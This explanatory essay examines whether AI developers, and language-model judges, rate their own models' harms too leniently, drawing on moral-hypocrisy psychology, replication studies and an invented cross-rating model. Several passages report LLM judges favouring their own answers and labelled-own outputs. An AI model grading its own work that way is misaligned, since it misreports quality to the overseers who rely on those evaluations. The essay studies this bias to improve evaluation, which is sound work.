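# Self-assessment bias in judging the harms of one's own AI models

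## What is self-assessment bias, and how could it be detected?

Self-assessment bias is the tendency to judge an act, product or output more favourably than one would if it were someone else's. For example, a writer is biased if she rates her own essay higher than she would have rated the same essay under a stranger's name, but not if she rates it highly only because it is good.

People, companies and AI models can all show self-assessment bias. Psychologists use the term moral hypocrisy for rating one's own transgression as more acceptable than the same transgression by someone else. A company can show the bias when it tests its own products. AI developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, and these judges can show what researchers call self-preference, a tendency to favour their own outputs or things linked to themselves.

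Self-assessment bias matters for AI safety because the companies that build the most capable models also produce much of the evidence on how dangerous those models are. There appears to be no controlled experiment in which AI developers rated the same harmful output twice, once labeled as their own model's and once as a rival's. Claims about developers therefore rely on analogies with ordinary people, other industries and AI models used as judges, and any of those analogies could fail.

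Psychology offers two ideas about where such leniency might come from. The first is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they want, whether or not they realise it. An engineer who looks for flaws in every alarming test result but accepts reassuring ones without scrutiny is doing this, even if each of her objections is fair. The second is the dual-process account, which holds that judgement comes from both fast, automatic responses and slower, effortful deliberation. On this account, leniency towards oneself could be an automatic response that deliberation corrects, or deliberation could produce it by finding excuses. Telling evaluators to slow down and think should help in the first case but might make the leniency worse in the second.

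Hagendorff (2020) argues in *AI virtues* that companies and research bodies working on AI ethics publish principles but pay little attention to the blind spots of the people meant to apply them. He cites earlier research in which ethical principles had no significant influence on technology developers' decisions. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how leniently developers judge their own models.

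### Who does the judging

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort evaluations by the evaluator's ties to the developer. First-party evaluation is done by the developer itself, second-party evaluation by its contractors, and third-party evaluation by bodies with no commercial or contractual tie to it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how outsiders can report flaws in AI systems, treats these as points along a spectrum of independence. This seems closer to practice, because an outside group that takes no fee may still have a contractual tie, such as an agreement on what it can publish. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they paid the outside tester, what the tester may reveal, and how much time and access the tester had.

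Most readers see the results in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Some of those tests help determine whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has reached it. A developer that decides the model has reached the threshold must pay for the safeguards or hold back the release.

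Leaving the whole job to outsiders has a drawback, because insiders know more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements can draw on deep inside access but lack the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have that credibility but lack the access. They also give two reasons why internal evaluation falls short. Developers cannot fully anticipate the external risks of what they build, and their incentives favour release. The first reason would apply even to a developer with perfect motives, so only the second concerns bias.

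### Why a favourable self-rating proves little

A developer can report that its model gives harmful answers less often than a rival's without favouring its own model. The report may simply be correct. The developer may also know something that changes how the evidence should be read, such as that an alarming transcript came from a simulation in which the model had no real tools. Or the two companies may have run different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable.

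*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same problem in research on model judges. When a model picks its own answer over another model's, the answer may be better, the model may be biased, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the choice alone.

A similar puzzle arises when people rate themselves above the average person. They know a good deal about themselves and little about strangers, so caution alone will lead them to rate strangers closer to the middle of the scale, creating a gap without any bias. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to separate out this part of the gap. They had online participants rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and also rate how desirable each trait was. For 270 participants, they then calculated how large the gap would be if each person had rationally inferred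 the average person's character from their own, given how typical people's self-ratings actually were. Rational inference accounted for the entire gap in sociability but almost none of the gap in morality. On their index, which measures how much more closely a trait's desirability tracks self-ratings than ratings of others, the moral gap was 0.54, of which rational inference could not explain 0.50.

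The study's benchmark was what the other participants claimed about themselves, not how they actually behaved. It therefore supports the claim that people deny strangers moral credit they readily give themselves, but it can't show who deserves that credit. The same method can still be applied to judgments of one's own AI models, by estimating how large a gap an unbiased judge would show and counting only the remainder as bias.

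### Leniency, selection and inaccuracy

Three different faults tend to go by the name of bias here, and they need different evidence.

Leniency means rating the same evidence more mildly. Selection affects which evidence exists and reaches the reader, through a developer's decisions about which tests to run, which to stop early and which to publish. Inaccuracy is how far an assessment is from the truth, whatever the cause.

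These can easily occur separately. A developer with very strict graders can still mislead people by publishing only four of its seven test suites. Graders who overlook a subtle kind of harm in every model's transcripts are inaccurate but not lenient towards their own side. Leniency can even produce an accurate result. Suppose a lab's graders overstate every model's harm rate by 6 points, then take 6 points off for their own model. The rate they report for their own model will be correct, but they are still biased, and their comparison with any rival will be off by 6 points.

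Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. Softening is a form of leniency and withholding is a form of selection, but the finished document looks the same either way. Evaluations run or paid for by a product's maker also tend to report better results than independent ones, and this tendency, called the developer effect, could likewise reflect either leniency or selection.

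### The cross-rating model

One way to isolate leniency is to have two makers grade the same material, their own and each other's. A simple model of what each grader does is:

rating = harm of the item + severity of the judge − L, if the item is the judge's own

Severity is how readily a judge calls things harmful in general. Leniency (L) is the number of points a judge takes off because the item is its own.

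In this invented example, Labs A and B each collect transcripts from their own model, and both labs grade both sets. Each cell shows the share of transcripts that the graders call harmful.

| | A's transcripts | B's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's graders | 20% | 30% |
| Lab B's graders | 26% | 24% |

Each lab wins its own contest. A finds its model 10 points less harmful than B's, and B finds its model 2 points less harmful than A's. Now take each lab's rating of A's model minus its rating of B's. Severity drops out, since the same graders produced both numbers. For lab A, what remains is the true difference minus L, and it comes to 20 − 30 = −10. For lab B it is the true difference plus L, and it comes to 26 − 24 = +2. Subtract the second from the first:

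(20 − 30) − (26 − 24) = −12 = −2L

So L is 6 points. Substituting this into either line gives a true difference of −4. A's model is less harmful by 4 points, not the 10 that A reports, and lab B ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Simpler comparisons don't reliably isolate the bias. Lab A rates its own model 10 points higher than B's, but that gap combines a real advantage with leniency. Comparing the two labs' ratings of A's model gives 26 − 20 = 6, which is correct only because the invented labs are equally severe. If B's graders were 5 points harsher on every model, that comparison would give 11, while the full calculation would still give 6.

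The result depends on some strong assumptions, most importantly that both labs are equally lenient toward their own models. If they aren't, we can infer from the four numbers only that the two labs' leniencies add up to 12 points. If lab A is fair and lab B underrates its own model's harm by 12 points, A's 10-point lead is real. If B is fair and A is lenient by 12 points, B's model is less harmful by 2 points.

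The model also assumes that the effects add together. This can't hold near zero, since if a lab's model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, that rate can't fall by 6 percentage points. Using odds instead of percentages partly fixes this.

The calculation also assumes that ownership is the only thing that makes a lab's graders treat its own model differently, which seems doubtful for AI developers. If lab A trained its model to avoid whatever lab A's rulebook calls harmful, the model will do well under that rulebook, and the calculation will count that advantage as leniency. Inside knowledge also skews the result, in either direction, because a lab may be better both at explaining away its own model's odd behaviour and at spotting when the behaviour is sinister.

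An estimate of L could also be due to chance. With 100 transcripts from each model, and treating the four percentages as independent samples, the standard error on L is about 4 points, so an estimate of 6 would not be convincing. The closest real exercise took place in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

A neutral judge removes the need to assume that labs are equally lenient, because it supplies the true difference directly and lets each lab have its own L. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to model judges. They collected 5,364 answers from nine language models, had the same nine models grade them, and had three trained people score each answer as a reference. Their regression predicts a judge's rating from the judge's general severity, the human score (weighted by how closely that judge follows human scores), and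 a term that applies only when the answer is the judge's own. Another term measures favour towards other models from the same developer.

In one simulated case, a judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own answer of identical quality. In another, the judge's own answers are worse than the rest, but its bias raises their scores to about the same level as the others, so it looks even-handed. The absence of a self-serving gap therefore doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, and a lab that rates its own model level with a rival's may be overrating it.

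The estimate of bias then depends on how reliable the neutral judge is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could be too high if their human raters missed real differences in quality. They also note that any preference the model judges have but the humans don't, such as for long answers, could be mistaken for self-bias or hide it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other language models as the reference instead of people, which is cheaper, but those models may be unreliable too.

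A judge that can't solve a problem will also sometimes pass a wrong answer, no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. A developer could similarly ask whether its safety team overlooks a given harm more often in its own model than in a rival's.

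The most direct test changes only the label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) told model judges that a selection was their own or someone else's, regardless of who had made it, with quality matched. The judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's. This affects how to read L, because cross-rating measures the difference between how a lab treats itself and how it treats its rival. Part of what looks like leniency towards a lab's own model may therefore be harshness towards the competitor's. Nobody appears to have run this labelling experiment on AI developers.

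### Where discretion enters a harm evaluation

Cross-rating detects leniency in grading existing transcripts. A developer also makes choices before and after grading, and self-interest can bias any of them.

1. The developer chooses the tests. It decides which harms to look for and with which questions, and it usually has some idea beforehand of where its model will do well.
2. It decides how hard to try to draw out bad behaviour. An afternoon of casual prompting and a month of attack by specialists will give very different rates for the same model, and the lower rate looks like safety.
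3. Its graders decide what counts. Is a vague answer about a poison a harmful answer, or a useless one?
4. It sets the threshold, and may do so, or revise it, after seeing the numbers.
5. It words the conclusion. "We found no evidence of the ability" and "we could not rule the ability out" can describe the same test.

Brundage and colleagues report internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date, which is relevant to the first two choices. Bringing in outsiders doesn't remove the problem by itself. They also find that when outside assessors work with non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

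Small concessions at successive stages of testing compound. In another invented case, a determined attacker could get harmful answers from a model 40% of the time. The testers make a decent effort and find three quarters of that, or 30%. The graders then give the model the benefit of the doubt in one case out of five, which lowers the measured rate to 24%. The developer's threshold is 25%, and it truthfully reports in the system card that the measured rate was below the threshold.

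## Do people judge their own wrongdoing more leniently than other people's?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question by giving people a chance to be slightly selfish. A participant splits two jobs, one pleasant and one tedious, between herself and a stranger, then says how fair or moral her choice was. Daniel Batson and his colleagues used this method to see whether people who take the better job try to look fair while doing it. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno later adapted Batson's method to compare how people rate the same selfish choice when they make it themselves and when they watch someone else make it. Only this later version measures self-assessment bias directly.

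### Batson's coin

The philosopher Sie (2015) describes the procedure in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*. The experimenters tell each participant that the study is about rewards and performance. One job earns a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other is dull and earns nothing. Alone and behind a closed door, the participant assigns one job to herself and the other to a second person. The experimenters assure her that this person, who does not actually exist, will never know anyone made a choice.

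*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In the first, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better job. Only one said afterwards that this was moral. Sie reports that, on a nine-point scale of how moral the choice had been, those who took the better job rated themselves 4.4 on average and those who took the dull one rated themselves 8.4. So far this is selfishness without much leniency, since people took the better job and admitted it wasn't admirable.

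In the second study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin to assign the jobs. Ten of the 20 participants did, and nine of those ten ended up with the better job. Fair coin flips would favour at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time, so some participants must have ignored the result or found a way around it. In the third study, participants could let the experimenter assign the jobs instead, and they were more likely to accept the assignment when it favoured them.

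People also thought better of themselves if they had flipped the coin. Among those who took the better job, people who had flipped rated their choice 7.11 out of 9, and people who hadn't rated it 3.56. Some of the flippers had won honestly and deserved the credit, so Batson's team later used a coin with coloured labels and watched through a gap in a papered-over window to see who lost the flip and took the better job anyway. Those people rated their choice 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better job without flipping. *Moral Hypocrisy: Addressing Some Alternatives* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) concluded that honest winners didn't account for the higher ratings.

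People can cheat on a coin flip and still feel better for having flipped, perhaps because they don't settle which side means what until they see it land. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) tested this explanation in *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* by labelling the coin, but the flips still came out unfairly. They concluded that people avoid comparing what they did with the standard they had accepted. When participants chose in front of a mirror, which made them more aware of themselves, the flips came out fair. But if nobody had stated a standard of fairness beforehand, participants facing the mirror adjusted their standard to fit what they had done.

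Other researchers doubt that self-deception is involved. In the three studies of *Moral Hypocrisy: Impression Management or Self-Deception?* (256 participants in total), people let a supposedly fair coin decide how to divide money only when they could fudge the result, so they presumably knew what they were doing. Sie also reports that more of Batson's participants used the coin (80%) when they expected the other person to hear how the decision was made, but they did not assign the jobs any more fairly.

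Batson's original groups were tiny, but *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016) used the same materials with 161 students. About 75% took the better job, although only two people said that giving it to oneself was the most moral option. Of the 81 who flipped a coin, 57 (70%) took the better job, well above the half expected from a fair coin but well below Batson's nine in ten. If everyone who won the flip took the better job, about two in five of the losers took it too, compared with the four in five implied by Batson's figures.

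People do bend a fair procedure in their own favour, but Defever's ratings leave it less certain that they approve of themselves much more for having used it. People who flipped rated themselves higher overall than people who didn't (7.05 against 4.96), but much of that gap comes from honest winners. Among those who took the better job, winners gave themselves 7.71, losers who took it anyway 5.06, and people who never flipped 4.32. Winners rated themselves significantly higher than both other groups. People who flipped and then cheated rated themselves at most 0.7 points higher than people who never flipped, and Defever doesn't report that difference as significant. The mirrors made no difference either.

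Sie objects more basically that taking the better job may not be wrong. Suppose two people kneel to help a stranger with spilled groceries and both spot an expensive bracelet at the same moment. Tossing a coin for it seems natural. But if one of them got there first and saw it alone, she has no obvious duty to share her luck with a latecomer. Batson's participant is arguably like the person who got there first. She may think she owes the other person an equal chance only because the experimenter has just told her that most people consider this fairest. If Sie is right, a participant who rates herself generously may be correct.

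This objection is weaker when different people rate the same choice. Taking the better job may be fine or shabby, but the answer can't depend on which of us takes it, at least if nothing else differs between us.

### Valdesolo and DeSteno's comparison

*Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue* (Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2007) reports a version of the experiment in which participants could choose between a short and a long option themselves or let a randomiser decide. According to Jones's blog (2011), the short option took 10 minutes and consisted of a brief survey and a photo hunt, while the long one took 45 minutes and combined logic puzzles with a tedious mental rotation task.

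A summary on a moral psychology blog, *Moral Hypocrisy* (2012), sets out the four conditions:

1. Participants in the self condition divided the tasks and then rated how fairly they had acted. All but two gave themselves the easy one.
2. In the second condition, participants watched someone else take the easy task and rated that person. The person they watched was working for the experimenters.
3. The in-group condition was the same, except that the experimenters had labelled the participant an "overestimator" or an "underestimator" and said that the person on screen shared the label.
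4. In the out-group condition the person on screen had the opposite label.

According to Jones, people rated the fairness of their own selfish choice at about 4 on a seven-point scale and a stranger's at about 3. They also rated someone who shared their meaningless label as fairer than someone who didn't. Northeastern University (2007), where both researchers worked, announced that people extend the leniency they show themselves to members of newly formed groups.

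The design is neat because it changes only who commits the act. But the study had 76 participants, or about 19 per condition. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a scale like this, the one-point gap would have a standard error of about half a point, and the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to two points.

Also, nobody in the study rated both her own choice and a stranger's, so the result can't show that any particular person was inconsistent. There is an innocent explanation for some of the gap too. A participant who took the easy task knows why she did it. Perhaps she had a class in half an hour, or suspected that the other participant wasn't real. People watching a video of someone taking the easy task don't know his reasons, and they could reasonably think a little less of him.

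Northeastern University reported that Valdesolo and DeSteno found the self–other gap again in a 2008 experiment that also gave some participants a memory task. The control group in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) also judged their own transgressions to be more acceptable than other people's. These results make it less likely that the 2007 gap was a fluke of one small sample, though the original researchers ran one of the two studies.

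### What failed to replicate

Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the 2007 study in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*. Preregistration means they published their plan before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose an analysis afterwards to suit the result. The first experiment had 610 participants, eight times as many as the original study.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes the experiment. Participants estimated the number of dots on a screen, and the researchers then randomly labeled them overestimators or underestimators. Participants discussed their groups in online chat rooms of four and said how much they valued belonging to them. Then either the participant or someone else assigned the two jobs, an 8-minute spot-the-difference test and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. The researchers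 excluded "altruists", who had volunteered for the harder job, because they had no selfish act to rate.

Overall, participants judged that out-group members had acted as fairly as in-group members. Only those who identified strongly with their group favoured it. So the claim about groups failed, because an arbitrary label was not enough to make people in general excuse their own side's selfishness and condemn the other side's.

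In the second experiment, Robertson and colleagues used 606 Democrats and Republicans instead of groups based on dot estimation. This time participants rated the other side's choices as less fair, even though the task had nothing to do with politics. How strongly participants were attached to their own party made no significant difference. Robertson and colleagues interpret the first result as favouritism towards one's own group and the second as hostility towards the other group, which they expect when groups compete for something only one of them can win. When they pooled both experiments, participants rated members of their own group as fairer overall.

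FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2007 study and marks it as failed. The conclusion in Robertson and colleagues' abstract is about groups, so the failure doesn't by itself show that people don't favour themselves. But participants in the first experiment did judge themselves, and the Association for Psychological Science reports that they generally saw out-group members as having acted as fairly as they themselves had. This is evidence against the self–other gap too, because if people excuse themselves and not others, the gap should be widest when the other person is in the out-group.

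With the altruists left out, everyone in the self condition had chosen the easy job, presumably in part because they thought that was acceptable. The people rating others weren't selected this way. This difference should have made self-ratings look more lenient than they really were, so the lack of a general gap is harder to explain away.

The original 4 against 3 came from a comparison with a stranger who had no group label, and neither the abstract nor the Association for Psychological Science's account reports that comparison separately. The offence was also smaller in the replication, where taking the easy job took up an extra 12 minutes of the other person's time, compared with 35 in 2007. People may have less to excuse when they have done less harm. Even so, anyone who relied on the 2007 result alone should now be less confident in the self–other gap, and much less confident that a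 trivial group label produces the same leniency.

### Do people overrate their own morality?

There is stronger evidence that people think too well of themselves in general. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students whether they and their classmates would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. The students expected 56% of their classmates to buy one, on average, while 83% said they would buy one themselves. When the sale took place, 43% did. In another study, students predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that their peers would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

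In both cases people predicted strangers fairly well and themselves badly. Tappin and McKay's study of moral superiority couldn't show who was wrong because it relied only on people's claims about themselves. Epley and Dunning filled that gap by counting flowers and dollars, and they found that the error was mostly in the self-predictions. Knowing a lot about yourself apparently doesn't help much if you ignore how people usually behave in your situation.

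These are forecasts, though, and a person can sincerely mean to buy a daffodil and then forget her purse. Overestimating how good you will be is different from excusing something bad you have already done, and someone who overestimates herself could still feel terrible about falling short.

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), participants read descriptions of common biases and rated themselves as less prone to them than other people. In a further study, people who had rated themselves better than average read about the tendency to do so, and most still insisted that their ratings were accurate or even too modest. Most members of a group can't be less biased than its median member, so some of them must be mistaken, although the ratings don't show which ones.

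This finding has replicated well. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies in preregistered experiments with 969 people in total, and found that participants rated themselves about one standard deviation less susceptible to bias than others. Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce this bias, since West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

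Asking an evaluator whether she is biased won't help to establish whether she is. An AI developer's safety staff may have read all of this research and sincerely believe that it describes other labs. But the blind spot concerns beliefs about bias, so someone who wrongly thinks she is less biased than her colleagues could still grade a given transcript exactly as they do.

### When people are as hard on themselves, or harder

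People don't always excuse their own wrongdoing. Batson's first participants took the better task for themselves, with no coin flip to justify it, and rated the morality of that choice as mediocre.

In a recent study of AI-assisted communication, people were slightly more lenient toward others than toward themselves when judging whether using AI was acceptable. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes the study, which Zoe Purcell and colleagues ran with 477 adults in the UK and 765 in the US. Participants considered examples of people using AI, openly or in secret, to create or alter text, audio and video. They rated how acceptable this was, and how likely they and other people were to do it.

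In a sense, this shows that people hold themselves to a higher standard, but participants in the US study also thought they were less likely than others to use the tools. They rated their own likelihood at 40 out of 100 and other people's at 71. Someone who doesn't expect to use AI to polish her messages gives up nothing by calling it unacceptable for herself. She may even be flattering herself, much like the students who expected to buy more daffodils than their classmates.

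Acceptability ratings also tracked expected behaviour more closely for people's own use than for other people's. People may set their standards by their habits, as Batson's participants did in front of the mirror, but they may equally set their habits by their standards, and the ratings can't distinguish the two. The data are from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so both habits and standards have probably changed since.

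The timing of the judgement may explain much of the conflict between these results. Purcell's participants were mostly judging something they didn't expect to do, whereas Valdesolo and DeSteno's had just done what they were judging and had a reason to want it excused. It is easy to be severe towards oneself before there is anything to excuse. An AI company's published safety policy is also a commitment made in advance, so it is weak evidence of how the company will judge a model that it has already trained and wants to sell.

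### How large and how general is the effect?

The evidence suggests that people rate a specific wrong of their own about zero to one point more leniently, on a seven-point scale, than the same act by someone else. The upper figure comes from about 19 people per condition, and the lower one from a much larger online study of a milder offence. Small published studies tend to overstate effects, because a small study usually needs a large effect to reach significance, so the true average for minor selfishness among strangers is probably well below one point. People's tendency to rate themselves as more moral or less biased than others is larger and much better established, but researchers measure it without comparing ratings of the same act, so it can't be used to estimate L, the leniency term in the cross-rating model.

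People also vary a good deal in how much more leniently they judge themselves than others. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found in *Being good to look good* that people who described themselves as highly moral judged others' transgressions more harshly than their own, mainly when they cared strongly about their reputation. Weiss, Burgmer and Mussweiler (2018) report that distrust promotes moral hypocrisy. Someone who has a public reputation for virtue to protect and works among competitors she doesn't trust may well be more lenient with herself than the average student.

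That description fits quite a few people at AI companies, but the experiments differ from a safety evaluation in ways that could make the bias either weaker or stronger there. The participants rated a single choice on a vague scale, with no written criteria, and nobody checked their ratings. A grader with a detailed rubric has less room to be lenient. But the students lost nothing by calling themselves unfair, while a lab that calls its own model dangerous may have to delay a release.

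Rival labs also resemble political parties more than groups formed by how people estimate numbers of dots, since they compete for the same customers and investors. If Robertson and colleagues' political result carries over to labs, a lab's estimate of its own model's harms could be about right, while its estimate for a competitor's model would be too harsh.

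## Is the leniency automatic or reasoned out?

Someone who has just taken the easier job could give herself the same rating whether she approved of her choice at once or had to talk herself into it. To tell the two apart, researchers interfere with people's thinking and see how the gap changes between how they judge themselves and how they judge others.

Researchers usually test this by imposing cognitive load, a second task such as remembering digits that leaves less capacity for deliberation. If leniency is automatic and deliberation corrects it, load should widen the gap between how people judge their own models and how they judge others', or leave it unchanged. If leniency depends on finding a justification, load should shrink or remove the gap.

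Both could be going on in the same person, so it helps to split up L, the leniency term from the cross-rating model:

L = A + k(E − C)

Here A is the leniency that arises without deliberation, E is the leniency that deliberation adds by finding excuses, and C is the leniency that deliberation removes by correcting for self-interest. k is how much the person can deliberate, with 0 for none and 1 for an ordinary unhurried judgement. Load, such as a memory task, lowers k, and extra time raises it. If load shrinks the gap, E must be larger than C. But A needn't be zero, because a memory task rarely stops people thinking altogether.

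### Valdesolo and DeSteno's memory task

In 2008 Valdesolo and DeSteno published a version of their task-assignment experiment that added cognitive load. According to Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites*, 85% of 42 participants gave themselves the short, easy task instead of letting a computer assign the tasks at random, and they thought this was fair. Another 43 people watched strangers do the same and thought it unjust. But when participants had to memorise long strings of numbers, they judged their own choice as harshly as a stranger's.

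Northeastern University (2008) presented the result as evidence that hypocrisy comes from deliberation. Valdesolo and DeSteno interpret it to mean that people first react badly to unfairness whoever commits it, then soften their reaction to their own unfairness because they want to justify themselves. Valdesolo told Live Science that, with time to think, "we construct arguments about why what we did wasn't that bad."

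Begley's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* reports that participants memorised the numbers after assigning the tasks and before judging. This order strengthens the design because memorising the numbers couldn't have changed who took the easy task. The distracted and undistracted participants should therefore have been equally selfish, with equally good or bad reasons.

The samples are small, however. About 36 people took the easy task, so each condition had about 18 if half of them judged it under load. Assuming the same spread as before (1.5 points), a drop in the gap from one point to zero would be only about one and a half standard errors. The real ratings may have been less scattered, but in a sample this small, a gap that has only shrunk can easily seem to vanish.

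Cognitive load would make it harder to remember and weigh a good reason for leniency, such as having a class in half an hour, just as it would make it harder to think of a weak excuse. So even if the result is right, it shows only that leniency needs deliberation, not whether that deliberation is honest.

### Imagined misdeeds

Two later studies from China found the same pattern with imagined rather than real transgressions. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *Be strict with self or others*, asked people to read about a transgression, committed either by themselves or by someone else, and rate it on a seven-point scale from extremely wrong to extremely right. People were more lenient towards themselves when they had no time limit, but not when they were under time pressure.

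In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tried to put people into an analytic or an intuitive frame of mind beforehand, and the analytic group showed more hypocrisy. Because there were only those two groups, the result can't show whether analytic thinking increased hypocrisy or intuitive thinking reduced it.

*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* compared cognitive load with another way of weakening deliberation. One group of students memorised a string such as f594jn8, while the control group memorised one such as 3333333. A third group did a Stroop task, in which they saw colour words, such as "red" written in blue, and had to resist the urge to read the word and name the colour of its letters instead. Psychologists use such tasks to produce ego depletion, a state in which earlier effort is supposed to have used up a person's self-control.

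The students then rated how acceptable various misdeeds were, some described as their own and others as someone else's. In a second study, students first looked at either neutral pictures, such as landscapes, or upsetting ones, such as violent and bloody scenes. The table shows how many points more acceptable they rated their own misdeeds than other people's.

| | Study 1 (150 students) | Study 2 (208 students), neutral pictures | Study 2, upsetting pictures |
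|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Memory load | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| Stroop task | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.41 |

Among calm students, cognitive load removed the gap between how leniently they judged themselves and how leniently they judged others, while the Stroop task widened it. Among students who had seen upsetting pictures, cognitive load made the gap wider than it was in the control group.

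A third study tested the behaviour of 157 students who had agreed to let a computer draw their task at random. The draw was rigged so that they always got maths problems. Among students who had seen neutral pictures, 48% of the control group ignored the draw and took a picture-matching game instead, compared with 11% of those under load and 74% of those who had done the Stroop task. After upsetting pictures, about 80% of every group took the game. The low figure under load fits the idea that people need an excuse to cheat, but distracted students may also simply accept the task they are shown.

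### Why distraction and tiredness gave opposite results

If cognitive load and the Stroop task both weaken deliberation, they should shift the gap between how leniently people judge themselves and others in the same direction, but they shift it in opposite directions. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* explains this conflict by saying that load uses up the mental capacity people need to make excuses for themselves, whereas the Stroop task uses up the self-control that restrains their natural bias towards themselves.

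These explanations are hard to reconcile. Under the load explanation, people are fair by default and become lenient through reasoning, whereas under the depletion explanation they are lenient by default and need self-control to be fair. The formula above fits both if tired people can still find excuses (E) but no longer bother to correct for self-interest (C), while distraction mostly blocks the excuses. But the experiments didn't measure excuses and corrections separately, so this is a guess.

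Timing may explain more, because students under load were still holding the string in memory while they judged, whereas students who did the Stroop task had finished it and were free to make excuses. The Stroop students had also just filled in a questionnaire about how difficult and draining the task was, which the control group answered only after judging. Being asked how exhausted they were might have given them a good excuse.

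The result with the upsetting pictures is the hardest to reconcile with the view that leniency needs spare mental capacity. The paper suggests that a bad mood brings deliberation back, but these students were still rehearsing their strings. It also suggests that different kinds of intuition compete, and it acknowledges that its explanations are mostly inferential. If a theory can explain both a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 1.24 under the same load by adding a mood, it doesn't rule out much.

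### Are effects this large credible?

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.8 is large. In Study 1, d was about 1.5 between load and control, 1.6 between the Stroop task and control, and 3.1 between the Stroop task and load. Tasks lasting a few minutes very rarely have an effect as large as 3.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means that a random student from the Stroop group would show a wider gap than a random student from the load group about 99 times in 100.

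The raw differences are less extraordinary, at about half a point between neighbouring groups. The values of d are so large because the students hardly differed from one another, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Some of this uniformity is expected because each student judged both herself and others, which cancels out her general severity, as in cross-rating. But the misdeeds described as her own were different from those described as other people's. People usually disagree about which misdeeds are worse, and a spread of 0.2 points would mean that these students hardly disagreed.

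The load was also weak. On a seven-point scale of how much the string had interfered with reading, students under load averaged 2.90 and the control group 2.14. If the harder string halved their deliberation, so that k fell from 1 to 0.5, then E − C would have to be 0.94 and A would have to be −0.44 for L to fall from 0.50 to 0.03. People would automatically judge themselves more harshly than others by almost half a point, and reasoning would more than offset this. This is possible, but no one in this debate has proposed it. The paper mentions sampling error and outliers as possible reasons for such large effects in a small sample.

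Ego depletion itself has replicated poorly. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues coordinated a test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and the effect was close to zero. Dang and colleagues later used a Stroop task to tire 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found an effect size of d = 0.10. If a Stroop task has so little effect on self-control, it probably doesn't double people's leniency towards themselves.

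The Stroop results should therefore count for little. The load results should count for somewhat more, because they agree with Valdesolo and DeSteno's findings and with Li and colleagues' time-pressure result, but a large preregistered replication would be stronger evidence than all of these.

### The case for automatic self-interest

*Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) argued nearly the opposite before any of these experiments. It starts with Arthur Andersen, an auditor who early in his career refused to approve a large client's inflated profits. His firm later described itself to new employees as its clients' business partner, and it collapsed after the Enron scandal. Moore and Loewenstein think that most professionals with such conflicts of interest never decide to be corrupt. They argue that self-interest influences people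 quickly, effortlessly and often without their knowledge, whereas working out what they owe to others takes thought, so self-interest affects their judgment first when the two conflict.

Some of the evidence also comes from load experiments. In one, people memorising seven digits were more likely to choose cake over fruit salad than people memorising two. In another, a Hispanic name made people more likely to think a suspect guilty, but only under load. If being fair to a competitor takes mental effort, as choosing fruit salad seems to, a distracted evaluator will favour her own side.

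But the people who chose the cake weren't judging whether it was right to choose it. Cognitive load could easily make people more likely to give in to a temptation while making it harder for them to excuse themselves afterwards. Moore and Loewenstein also cite role-playing studies in which people formed self-serving views of what was fair even with no money at stake. These studies are much closer to self-assessment bias and suggest that people easily slip into a partisan view, but they don't show what happens to that view under load.

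Moore and Loewenstein also write that deliberation often rationalises decisions people have made for other reasons, which is close to Valdesolo and DeSteno's conclusion. So the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people can want a favourable verdict automatically and still need some deliberation to reach one.

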